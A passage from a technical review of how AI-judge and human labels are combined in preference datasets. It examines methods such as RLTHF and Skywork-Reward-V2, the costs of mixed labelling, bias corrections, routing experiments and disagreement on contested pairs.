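| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, no amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full RLTHF | 87.7% | 83.7% |

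Without amplification and back-off, about 8,000 well-chosen human labels raised accuracy on HH-RLHF by only 0.8 points. The wrong AI labels left in the training data seem to have outweighed the corrections. Back-off probably mattered more than amplification, because runs with back-off but no amplification started slowly but did comparatively well in later rounds.

The experiments lack a run of the full loop with randomly chosen pairs. In AURA, random choice did only about half a point worse. Another useful baseline would be a reward model trained on the 9,700 human labels alone, which would show how much GPT-4o's labels add.

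Repeating the loop for four rounds raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with having people label the same number of pairs all at once. The first reward model learns GPT-4o's biases, but after people correct some of GPT-4o's labels, the next model ranks the pairs differently, which can expose some of the consistent mistakes that a single pass would miss. Repeating the loop also made the choice of first judge less important. GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 behind on TL;DR, but with 10% human labels the gap was less than half a point on both.

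### Where the "human" labels came from

Xu and colleagues simulated the annotators by looking up labels in the existing datasets instead of having people label pairs, which is common and saves a lot of money. But first they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction (25% of labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). They used the resulting labels as the ground truth in all the experiments, including for the simulated annotators' answers and the "fully human-labelled" dataset used for comparison.

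This step keeps the original labels that match the reward model's preference and changes the rest to match it. Every "human" label then matches the reward model's preference, so the simulated annotator is a reward model.

This favours RLTHF in three ways. First, the simulated annotator never makes random mistakes, so repeating its labels four times does no harm. Second, its preferences are easy for another reward model to learn. The paper describes only one reward-model design, so the simulated annotator and the models that had to learn its preferences were probably of the same kind. Third, RLTHF assumes that labels that contradict the general pattern are probably wrong, and the researchers had already reversed all such labels in the ground truth.

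The simulated annotator also makes the saving in human work look larger than it is. It was trained on all 161,000 original labels, so each of the 9,700 labels it supplied to RLTHF draws on the full dataset. A developer who hired people to label 9,700 new pairs would get noisy individual opinions instead.

As a rough estimate, suppose the reward model was right about every reversed label, so that real annotators are wrong 25% of the time. If they err independently, a majority of five would be right on about 90% of pairs. Collecting five labels for each of 9,700 pairs would take about 48,000 labels, 30% of the original number, and would still leave more errors than the simulated annotator made.

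The gains would probably also be smaller if measured against the original labels. If a quarter of the HH-RLHF test labels were reversed, and errors were spread evenly over reversed and unreversed pairs, RLTHF's 89.6% would correspond to about 70% agreement with the original labels and GPT-4o's 74.7% to about 62%. The gain would then be about 7 points instead of 15. Errors are probably not spread evenly, so these figures are only rough estimates of the effect.

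Xu and colleagues say they changed the labels because both datasets contain many human mistakes, which end up in the same part of the curve as the difficult pairs that RLTHF sends to people. With the original labels, RLTHF would have selected wrong human labels and trained on them repeatedly, which the researchers considered an unfair penalty. They expect real annotators to make fewer mistakes with fewer pairs to label.

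That could be true, but the experiments don't test it. People may also make more mistakes when they see only difficult pairs. Wang and colleagues cite an average agreement of only about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on this kind of data. Any developer using RLTHF would face noise in the human labels, but the changed labels remove it from the test.

The researchers also checked whether the reversed labels were better for training. They trained a small language model with DPO on different sets of labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the same model before DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons that the DPO-trained model won:

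| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random "human" labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

With about 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. Flipping clearly helped on HH-RLHF, but its effect on TL;DR could be due to chance. The HH-RLHF result shows that the reversed labels were more useful on average, at least according to an AI judge, but it doesn't show that people would have chosen them. Many of the reversed pairs probably had reward differences only slightly below zero, where GPT-4 agreed with the original label about half the time in Wang and colleagues' study.

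RLTHF beat the "full human labels" baseline, which used the flipped labels, by 2.4 points on HH-RLHF and 2.1 on TL;DR. Both gaps are about twice their sampling error. Xu and colleagues attribute the win to removing noisy pairs from the reward model's training data. RLTHF beat the original human labels by a larger margin, but those labels were not a demanding standard by this measure, since GPT-4o's labels alone came within two points of them on both datasets.

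Starting from GPT-4o's labels, RLTHF used fewer than 10,000 answers to recover most of a consistent set of preferences that differed from GPT-4o's on about a quarter of pairs. The headline figures support this result, but not the broader claim of "human-level labels for 6% of the work". The result is useful if a company's own experts apply a clear standard that a general model's labels don't reflect. Testing whether the method works with ordinary annotators would require running it with real ones and scoring it against several independent human labels per test pair.

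### Flipping labels or removing them

RLTHF's automatic flipping is also risky. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, including flipping or removing labels that reward models contradict. They trained a model with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a separate reward model. In the table, "own models" means eight reward models trained on the dataset being cleaned, and "outside models" means a majority vote of six public reward models.

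| Dataset | No cleaning | Own models, remove | Own models, flip | Outside models, remove | Outside models, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Flipping labels based on a dataset's own reward models made the results worse on three datasets and almost no different on UltraFeedback. Removing the pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels. Anthropic-HH is the same data as HH-RLHF, so the result there is the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found in their check. The two studies used different base models, quality measures and rules for choosing which labels to flip, so neither result settles the question.

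Yeh and Li found a likely reason when they read 50 of the pairs that the outside models had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as only a greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither answer to these prompts was very good, so flipping the label could not help. Some of the other flagged labels were already correct. Flipping also fails when both answers are harmful, because it teaches the model to prefer one harmful answer to another.

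The best method overall was to remove pairs whose labels most of the outside models contradicted. This supports RLTHF's back-off step, which also leaves out doubtful labels. A cautious developer could remove the pairs that RLTHF would flip, or have people check a random sample of them before flipping the rest. However, when the unusual labels reflect a minority's real preferences, removing them makes the data represent that minority less well.

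Yeh and Li had no correct labels to compare against, so they could not count how many flips were mistakes. Their results depend on how a reward model scored the trained models' answers, and that model has biases too.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

RLTHF looks for conflicts between a reward model and the labels it was trained on. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the reward model's predictions with labels that people have verified. This can expose a consistent error by the AI annotators if the verified set contains examples of it. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) instead requests more feedback where the reward model conflicts with the language model that developers are training.

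The Skywork project collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and tried to work out which labels to keep. More than 99% of the pairs contained AI-written prompts or answers. The first stage covered about a million pairs over eight rounds:

1. **Descriptions.** Language models describe each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it is, what a good answer needs and how to choose between the two.
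2. **Human verification.** People correct these descriptions and choose the better answer. They may use search engines and AI models, but must make the final decision themselves. They discard a pair if they cannot decide.
3. **Testing.** The developers train a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-verified ones.
4. **Finding hard pairs.** For each verified pair, a program retrieves similar pairs from the unverified data. If the reward model got the verified pair wrong, the program retrieves eight. If the model gave the right label a probability p above 0.5, it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.
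5. **Guided AI labels.** Several AI models label the retrieved pairs and vote. Their prompts include up to eight similar pairs that people have verified.

A correct prediction made with 60% probability leads to four new pairs, while one made with 95% probability leads to a single new pair. Most new labels therefore go to the kinds of pairs where the reward model does badly.

The human labels here test the reward model, guide the search for difficult pairs and serve as examples for the AI annotators. They also train a second reward model, called the gold model, which learns only from verified pairs. In RLTHF, by contrast, a human label mainly corrects one pair and then influences others through training.

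The second stage used no human labour. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair needed no new label. If it disagreed, the AI annotators labelled the pair using human-verified examples. A further filter kept pairs whose original label agreed with the gold model and with either the AI annotators or the best first-stage model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without new labels. In the end, the project kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

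Liu, Zeng and colleagues say that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, or under 2% of the final dataset. The actual number may be much lower, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

### How much the human labels added

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved the reward model. By contrast, with about 290,000 curated pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

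To separate the effect of human guidance, the researchers ran the first stage again with only AI annotators and the reward model as filters. The table gives average benchmark scores:

| Data used for training | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Same, plus flipped labels | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
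| Same, plus flipped labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance raised the final score by 4.8 points without flipping and by 8.5 points with flipping. Flipping added four points when combined with human guidance but made almost no difference without it.

A separate human review of samples of pairs that different reward models would have kept or flipped helps explain why. Reviewers agreed with only 57% of the flips chosen by one older public model and 61% of those chosen by another, so many of those flips would have replaced a right label with a wrong one. They agreed with 88% of the flips chosen by the gold model alone and 92% of those chosen by the gold model and the best first-stage model together. Flipping can therefore work well if the model that chooses the flips was trained on carefully verified labels. Yeh and Li's weaker results may partly reflect less reliable models, although better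 models would not fix the poor prompts they found.

The people providing "human guidance" had AI-written descriptions, search engines and AI tools to help them. In a test of the first round, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, which is within the variation of up to 0.6 points between the sets of pairs used in the comparison. Adding the descriptions raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure raised it to 3.2.

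Most of the benefit thus came from people working with clear criteria and good tools. The experiments don't show how well AI annotators would do with the same tools and no people. The run without human guidance scored lower, but its AI models voted on labels with no verified examples to follow, so the result does not prove that a person must check the labels. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues could not afford to use the strongest ones at scale.

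Their comparison of annotation methods has a similar problem. It scores each method against verified labels from people who used AI tools, which favours methods that share those tools' mistakes. AI annotators guided by human-verified examples matched the verified labels on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones, while people without AI tools matched them on 81% and 76%. These results cannot show that guided AI annotators are better judges than people.

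Skywork's evidence is still stronger than RLTHF's in one important respect, because real people supplied the labels and the final models were tested on outside benchmarks. But those benchmarks mostly reward clear or checkable preferences, and annotators prioritized objective pairs with little controversy, so the results are less informative about pairs on which informed people disagree.

Many errors probably remain even in the curated data. When people reviewed a sample of the pairs that the two reward models had kept, they disagreed with 14% of the labels. At that rate, a reviewer would reject about 3.6 million of the labels in the 26 million pairs, though some of these would be close calls, where a second reviewer might agree with the label.

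## What mixed datasets cost and how good they are

A developer choosing what share of labels comes from humans needs to know how much quality each extra dollar buys. A cost-quality curve shows this by plotting quality against the money spent on labels. Quality can be measured by the share of labels that are right, the accuracy of a reward model trained on them, or the win rate of the finished language model, which is how often a judge prefers its answers to reference answers.

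### Why the measures disagree

Label accuracy can be a poor guide to reward-model accuracy because random errors do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. If each label is a choice between two answers, about a quarter of the labels in that run were wrong, and correcting them all would gain less than nine points. Biased errors do more harm, so two datasets with the same label accuracy can produce reward models of different quality.

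A reward model's accuracy also only partly predicts how well it trains a language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy strongly predicts results when a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the best. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the two models came from the same lineage. Such gaps may arise because a benchmark's prompts and answers can differ from those the reward model scores during the language model's training, a possibility Razin and colleagues (2025) discuss in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

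*R-Align* (2026) compared reward models that write out their reasoning. The reward models' label accuracy only weakly predicted the performance of the language models trained with them. On one benchmark, a score that also included reasoning quality correlated at 0.95 with that performance.

The win rate comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but it is the most expensive of the three to measure, and it depends on who judges the answers.

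### The price of a mixed dataset

If the AI judge labels all N pairs and people also label a share q of them, the labels cost

N × c_a + q × N × c_h + T × c_h,

where T is the number of extra human labels needed to train or calibrate the router. The table gives the cost for 100,000 pairs at $0.01 per AI label, leaving out the router's labels.

| Price of a human label | People label everything | People label 6% | Mixed cost as a share of all-human cost |
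|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $30,000 | $2,800 | 9.3% |
| $1.30 | $130,000 | $8,800 | 6.8% |
| $60 | $6,000,000 | $361,000 | 6.0% |

The 6% is the human share at which Xu and colleagues reported a gain of about 15 points with simulated annotators. The $0.30 price is within the $0.10 to $0.70 per pair that Liu and colleagues estimate for Skywork. The $60 price is for a 45-minute expert judgment, like those in the study of research plans, at an assumed $80 an hour.

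Human labels make up most of the bill once the human share exceeds c_a / c_h, which is 0.8% at $1.30 per human label and 3.3% at $0.30. Choosing a cheaper judge is therefore often a mistake. A judge that costs two cents per pair instead of one adds $1,000 to the bill, but if its better labels let the developer reduce the human share from 6% to 5%, that saves $1,300 at $1.30 per human label.

The human labels used to calibrate or train a router can cost nearly as much as labels for the pairs it sends to annotators. At $1.30 per label, calibrating on 500 pairs costs $650 and training on 5,000 costs $6,500, compared with $7,800 for the pairs sent to annotators. Both sets of labels can stay in the dataset, although a random sample mostly covers pairs that a good AI judge has already labelled correctly. Having three people label each pair sent to annotators would raise the total, excluding the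 router's own labels, from $8,800 to $24,400.

### Human and synthetic data for the same money

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic preference data bought with the same budget. For the synthetic data, AI models wrote the prompts and answers and also chose the better answer. The researchers trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, giving helpful chatbot answers and summarizing Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers, then applied DPO using the same pairs. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts.

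The $1.30 price for human annotation comes from an earlier project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from chatbots. That project spent at least $60,000 on 39,000 to 45,000 conversations, or about $1.30 to $1.55 each, and Banerjee and colleagues used the low end. But the crowdworkers also had to write their side of the conversation, so choosing between two finished answers could cost less.

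The researchers priced the synthetic data by counting tokens and applying a commercial provider's rates. Helpfulness pairs cost $0.0102 each and summary pairs $0.0194. Nearly all of the money went to labelling, because Qwen-3-32B voted 32 times on each pair. For the helpfulness data, writing the conversations cost $16 and judging them cost $1,053. A single vote costs about $0.0003, and on average 92% of the votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority. Using one vote per pair would have made the helpfulness data about 20 times cheaper and changed less than a tenth of the labels.

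The same money therefore bought very different amounts of data:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars on helpfulness and the first $100 on summaries. After that, win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that more pairs from one small generator and one labelling model add little new information.

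Human data took many more pairs to improve the models. With up to 769 pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of chatbot answers that annotators compared under explicit guidelines, the models stayed close to their untrained win rates. This is unsurprising at 76 pairs, which provide only about ten training steps in each phase. With 10,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, Llama and Qwen exceeded their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not.

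On summaries, Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human-labelled pairs. Recovering that loss took about 6,000 pairs ($7,800). With 12,000 pairs, the win rate reached 53%, well below Qwen's best result with synthetic data.

The difference in price explains only part of these results. About 5,200 synthetic summary pairs produced most of the available improvement, while 10,000 human-labelled pairs fell short of the best synthetic result for all three models. So the synthetic data seems to have been better per pair as well as per dollar. One likely reason is that the models learned to imitate the chosen answers, and the synthetic answers came from a recent chatbot. If so, the advantage came from the answers themselves and isn't evidence of whether humans or AI judges label pairs better.

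The human datasets also differed greatly from one another. Training on SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit comment scores, lowered win rates in all three model families. Keeping only four question-and-answer forums, requiring a large difference in scores and taking one pair per post did not solve the problem. Reddit scores reflect visibility and humour as well as helpfulness, and forum comments are poor examples of how a chatbot should answer. Anthropic's HH data fell between SHP and HelpSteer3, even though the helpfulness test prompts came from the same source as HH.

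Banerjee and colleagues repeated the comparison with human prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern. The result could change at Skywork's prices. If a human-labelled pair cost $0.10, the 10,000 HelpSteer3 pairs would cost $1,000, and human data would beat synthetic data at equal cost for Llama and Qwen on helpfulness.

### Mixing without routing

The researchers also trained models on mixtures costing $13,000, with 95% to 99% of the money spent on human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that even the 99/1 split contained more synthetic helpfulness pairs (12,700) than human ones (9,900).

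Almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two pure sources. For Llama on summaries, the mixtures had win rates of 52% to 56%, compared with 72% for the best synthetic run and 59% for the best human run. The only exceptions were for Qwen on helpfulness, where individual runs at two of the splits slightly beat the best human result, but the average of each pair of runs did not.

The comparison is a little unfair to the mixtures, because the "best" synthetic result is the highest score across several budgets, picked after the test. But neither that nor a shortage of data can explain a gap of 16 points or more, since the 99/1 summary mixture contained 99% of the human pairs plus 6,700 synthetic ones. The human and synthetic pairs probably taught different styles. Summaries from the mixed models averaged 37 tokens, compared with 92 for models trained on synthetic data and 213 for those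 trained on human data.

The experiment had no router, so these results do not show that routing fails. Nobody used human labels to correct the AI's mistakes, and the human and synthetic pairs had different prompts and answers. With routing, the pairs stay the same and only some of the labels change, so the style of the answers changes much less. The experiment does show that adding a second preference dataset without checking whether its answers suit the task can reduce quality.

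The AI-scored win rates are another reason for caution. If the labelling model and the evaluating model both rate a certain style higher than people do, training on the AI labels teaches that style and raises the win rate, an advantage that human labels don't provide. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges are biased towards models trained on data from the judge itself, its ancestors or descendants, or other models in its family.

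Banerjee and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by using a generator, a labelling model and an evaluation judge from different families. Length bias is also an unlikely explanation, because models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter answers. But the judge was instructed to rule against overlong or repetitive summaries before weighing their content, which could have hurt the models trained on human data.

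Two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the rates were 78% and 66% with the judge, but only 60% between the two researchers. With so few comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about six points. Overall agreement also cannot show whether the judge's mistakes favour synthetic data. Testing that would require people to score the models trained on each source separately.

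### Correcting the judge's bias with a few human labels

Even when all the pairs come from one source, adding a few human labels does not remove the judge's bias. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that simple mixing may even reinforce it. Suppose the judge picks the long answer in all of 100 similar pairs, although the short answer is better. People label six of the pairs, chosen at random, and pick the short answer each time. The training set then has 94 labels for the long answer and six for the short one, and a reward model fitted to them scores the long answer ln(94/6) = 2.75 points higher.

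Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, use the human labels to estimate the judge's error and subtract it. Their loss is

average over all pairs of loss(AI label) + average over human-labelled pairs of [loss(human label) − loss(AI label)].

In the example, each human label counts 100/6 (about 16.7) times, and the AI label on the same pair counts about −15.7 times. The six human labels contribute a total weight of 100 for the short answer. The AI labels on those six pairs contribute −94 for the long answer, which cancels the 94 AI labels on the other pairs. The model therefore trains as if people had labelled all 100 pairs. The disadvantage is that a mistake in a human label also counts about 16.7 times.

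Pham and colleagues tested this on pairs of images. With human labels for a random 25% of the pairs, their method did nearly as well as training on human labels for all of them. Xia and colleagues developed a similar correction for text that also works when the human-labelled and AI-labelled data contain different answers. It gives more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones. In their tests, it did better than simple mixing.

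The correction depends on how likely each pair was to get a human label, which is easy to work out when the developer chooses pairs at random. If a router has a 20% chance of sending a pair to a human, the correction from that pair counts five times. But a threshold router never sends the pairs the judge is most confident about, and no weight can make up for pairs that had no chance of a human label.

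### Curves for a fixed set of items

The best evidence on routing comes from experiments that change only who labels the items. Most of the recent ones I could find use classification tasks with known answers, and only a few involve preferences.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, had GPT-4o label images and texts and then estimate how likely each label was to be wrong. Simulated reviewers replaced the most doubtful labels with those of the original dataset. For each dataset, the researchers set the human share equal to GPT-4o's error rate, the smallest share that could fix every mistake. They then trained a small model on the results. The table gives its test accuracy:

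| Task | Human share | AI labels only | Routed, standard loss | Routed, modified loss | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in small images | 11.5% | 81.6% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| Clothing | 21.8% | 82.9% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 93.0% |
| Car models | 9.6% | 83.7% | 85.9% | 86.0% | 87.9% |
| Emotion in text | 18.0% | 79.0% | 80.8% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Irony in text | 33.8% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 70.2% |
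| Questions about medical scans | 30.2% | 61.0% | 61.8% | 67.0% | 67.8% |

With the standard loss, routing closed between 12% and 75% of the gap between AI and human labels. The modified loss did better on every task. For a threshold router, it seems mainly to weight AI labels differently from human ones. Xu and colleagues also found that well-chosen human labels helped little until the team changed how much the remaining AI labels influenced training.

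But reweighting can also sharply reduce accuracy. Another version chose items for human labeling with probabilities proportional to their estimated error, then weighted each human label by the inverse of its probability. Some probabilities were very small, so a few labels received enormous weights, and accuracy on car models fell to 11.5%.

Lin and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, so sending an item to a human can never make its label worse. Their main comparison also has no run that sends the same number of randomly chosen items to humans, so it shows the value of the extra human labels but not how much the selection contributed.

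Zeng, Huang and colleagues (*HyPAC*, 2026) looked for the cheapest way to stay below a set error rate. Their router uses two uncertainty thresholds. It keeps a cheap model's labels when uncertainty is low, passes moderately uncertain items to a slower reasoning model, and sends the rest to people. On a set of mathematics problems, it cut costs by 78.5% compared with using only people, with errors below 5%. This study also treats human labels as always right.

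AI labels can also produce better classifiers by covering more items. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to recognize hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. About 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 cost $28 and produced better classifiers than 3,800 human labels priced at $316. The test labels came from people, so an AI judge's preferences cannot explain the result. GPT-5.2 had this advantage only when the prompt contained the same two yes-or-no questions that the annotators answered, so improving the instructions may help more than buying extra labels.

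The human price of $0.083 is an average per comment, and some comments had three or six annotators. The average price per judgment was about $0.05. The 3,800 training comments had one annotator each, so at that rate their human labels cost about $190, and the AI labels were about seven times cheaper rather than eleven.

Hakimi and colleagues also tested four ways of choosing which comments to label, and none reliably beat random choice. Those methods were designed to find the comments most useful for training the classifier, not the judge's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' AURA is designed to find the judge's mistakes, but its selection brought only a small gain, and random pairs did 1.4 points better than selected ones when the network that compares pairs was untrained.

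Removing doubtful labels is cheaper than correcting them. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) used a very small model to label Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A larger model trained on only the 30% of these labels with the highest confidence scored 70.0 on average, compared with 66.7 when trained on all the AI labels and 65.7 when trained on the human labels. A router may therefore help simply because it identifies labels that the developer should drop.

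### Where the curve bends

If a router could rank pairs perfectly by gain, the first human labels would add the most and each later group would add less. In the invented example from the budget section, the curve bends at $210, where the hard pairs run out, and turns down after $310. A real router finds fewer of the useful pairs early, so its curve rises more slowly and has a less obvious bend.

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) found large gains from the first human items, even without a router. It gradually replaced human training items with synthetic ones for fact-checking and question answering, keeping the total number fixed. In a set of 5,000 items, having 125 human ones (2.5%) was reliably better than having none. But AI models have improved a lot since 2024, and the human and synthetic items differed in more than their labels.

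A stronger judge raises the starting point of the curve and leaves less for people to correct. Suppose people are right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent of the judge's:

| Judge's accuracy | Opportunity | Risk | Change in right labels from sending 1,000 random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 18% | −100 |
| 95% | 4% | 19% | −150 |

With the 95% judge, people would correct 40 labels in a random 1,000 and change 190 correct labels to wrong ones. A smaller share of labels is then worth sending to people, and the router has to be more selective to gain anything. This matters for the studies above, since Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o and the models in Banerjee and colleagues' study had at most 32 billion parameters. In the tests of the commercial judge JEV, a single judgment from GPT-6 Astra cost about 1.2 cents, close to the price of 32 votes from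 Qwen-3-32B.

Experts can correct labels that crowdworkers can't, but each dollar spent on them adds fewer correct labels. If a crowdworker charges $1.30 per label and is right on 80% of hard pairs, while the judge is right on 60%, each additional correct label costs $6.50. On specialist pairs where crowdworkers do no better than the judge's 60%, buying their labels adds no accuracy. An expert who charges $60 per label and is right 95% of the time would add correct labels there at about $171 each. A developer should therefore buy the cheaper crowdworker corrections first, then pay experts only where a correct label is worth the higher price.

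### A comparison at equal cost

None of these studies compares routed, random and pure labels on the same preference pairs and on the same budget, with people judging the trained models. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that future work test a related question, whether a small amount of targeted human data could raise the best result from synthetic data.

A suitable experiment could start with 20,000 pairs and a budget of $3,000. At $0.01 and $1.30 per label, the main options are:

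| Plan | Human labels | Pairs used for training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 0 | 20,000 | $200 |
| People alone | 2,307 | 2,307 | $3,000 |
| AI judge, random pairs sent to people | 2,153 | 20,000 | $3,000 |
| AI judge, routed pairs sent to people | 2,153, including the router's training labels | 20,000 | $3,000 |
| AI judge, doubtful pairs removed | 0 | 17,847 | $200 |

The AI-only plans leave $2,800 unspent, so the experiment should also include a version that spends some of it on a stronger judge. Researchers would need to train with both ordinary and corrected losses, because combining the labels poorly could hide the benefit of choosing the right pairs. Repeating the experiment at several budgets would show how each plan's results change with the budget.

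The routed and random plans cost the same and use the same pairs, so the difference between the resulting models would measure the value of choosing which pairs people label. That difference may be only a point or two. If people compared the two models' answers directly on 2,048 prompts, the win rate would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. With 10,000 prompts the standard error would fall to 0.5 points, but at $1.30 per comparison the judgments would cost $13,000, more than four times the cost of the labels in either training set. The experiment would also require several training runs per plan, since two runs on the same data can differ by as much as the effect being measured.

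## Contested questions and who gets to answer them

Label accuracy makes sense only when a pair has a right label. A hard item, which might ask whether a proof contains an error, has one because informed people would accept the answer once someone found it. Informed people keep disagreeing about contested items, such as whether a chatbot should describe ways to punish a pet physically, so these items have no right label.

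If five of nine annotators choose A, the labels alone don't show whether the other four missed something or want something different from an answer. One test is to give the annotators what they may have lacked, such as evidence, time or clearer instructions, and see whether they then agree.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) and 13 language models classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, all following the same written rules. On one task, chance-corrected agreement among the three researchers was only about 0.27. It rose to 0.64 after they rewrote the rules for that task with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. They probably agreed more partly because they had written the new rules and had already seen the texts. But several recent models also reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with the researchers, so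 much of the original disagreement seems to have come from the instructions.

A clear rule can hide a disagreement without resolving it. If a developer tells annotators to always prefer the shorter answer, they will agree more about length, but only because the developer decided for them.

### How a router stops asking people

Suppose people split 55/45 on a pair, and the judge picks the majority's side 80% of the time. If "right" means the majority's choice, one person's label is right 55% of the time. The gain from sending the pair to one annotator instead of the judge is 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25, so a router that maximizes agreement with the majority never sends it, even if human labels are free. A majority vote of five people would be right only 59% of the time, and it would take about 70 people to match the judge.

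Now suppose the data contains 1,000 such pairs, each with a detailed answer that 55% of people prefer and a brief one that 45% prefer:

| Who labels the pairs | Detailed answer wins | Brief answer wins | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person per pair | 550 | 450 | ln(550/450) = 0.20 |
| AI judge | 800 | 200 | ln(800/200) = 1.39 |

The judge's labels match the majority more often, but they make a slight preference look strong. A reward model trained on them predicts that 80% of people want the detailed answer. A judge that always sided with the majority would have perfect accuracy when scored against the majority's choice, but its labels would not reflect the minority's preference at all.

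The 80% figure is invented, and a real judge's advantage on contested items can be smaller than it looks. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* includes 200 descriptions of code changes on which six raters' scores differed by at least two points. GPT-4's agreement with the raters' median score was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. But a median is steadier than one person's score, and when the researchers compared each rater with the median of the other five, agreement rose to 0.57. The remaining difference could be due to chance.

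Selecting items by disagreement also makes human raters look worse than they are. In another test, the researchers called a code summary contested if two raters disagreed about it, then put a third rater in the judge's place. The third rater beat the human baseline by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, more than GPT-4-turbo did (0.26 and 0.30). A developer who uses the same raters to find contested items and to measure human accuracy will underestimate people and leave too many of these items with the AI judge.

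### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had labelled each pair of answers. They counted a pair as split if annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

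The researchers read samples of the split pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed. A pair could have more than one reason:

| Reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
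| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row clearly describes hard items, where some annotators may have missed a mistake. Unclear prompts are a separate problem that a clarifying question could often solve. Most of the other disagreements concern style, so a router that doesn't send contested pairs to people mostly stops asking them about length and formatting. Disagreements about safety and refusals are rarer, and their frequency varies by dataset.

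Filtering can also remove contested pairs from a dataset before routing begins. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and the researchers had to recover the missing annotations for their study.

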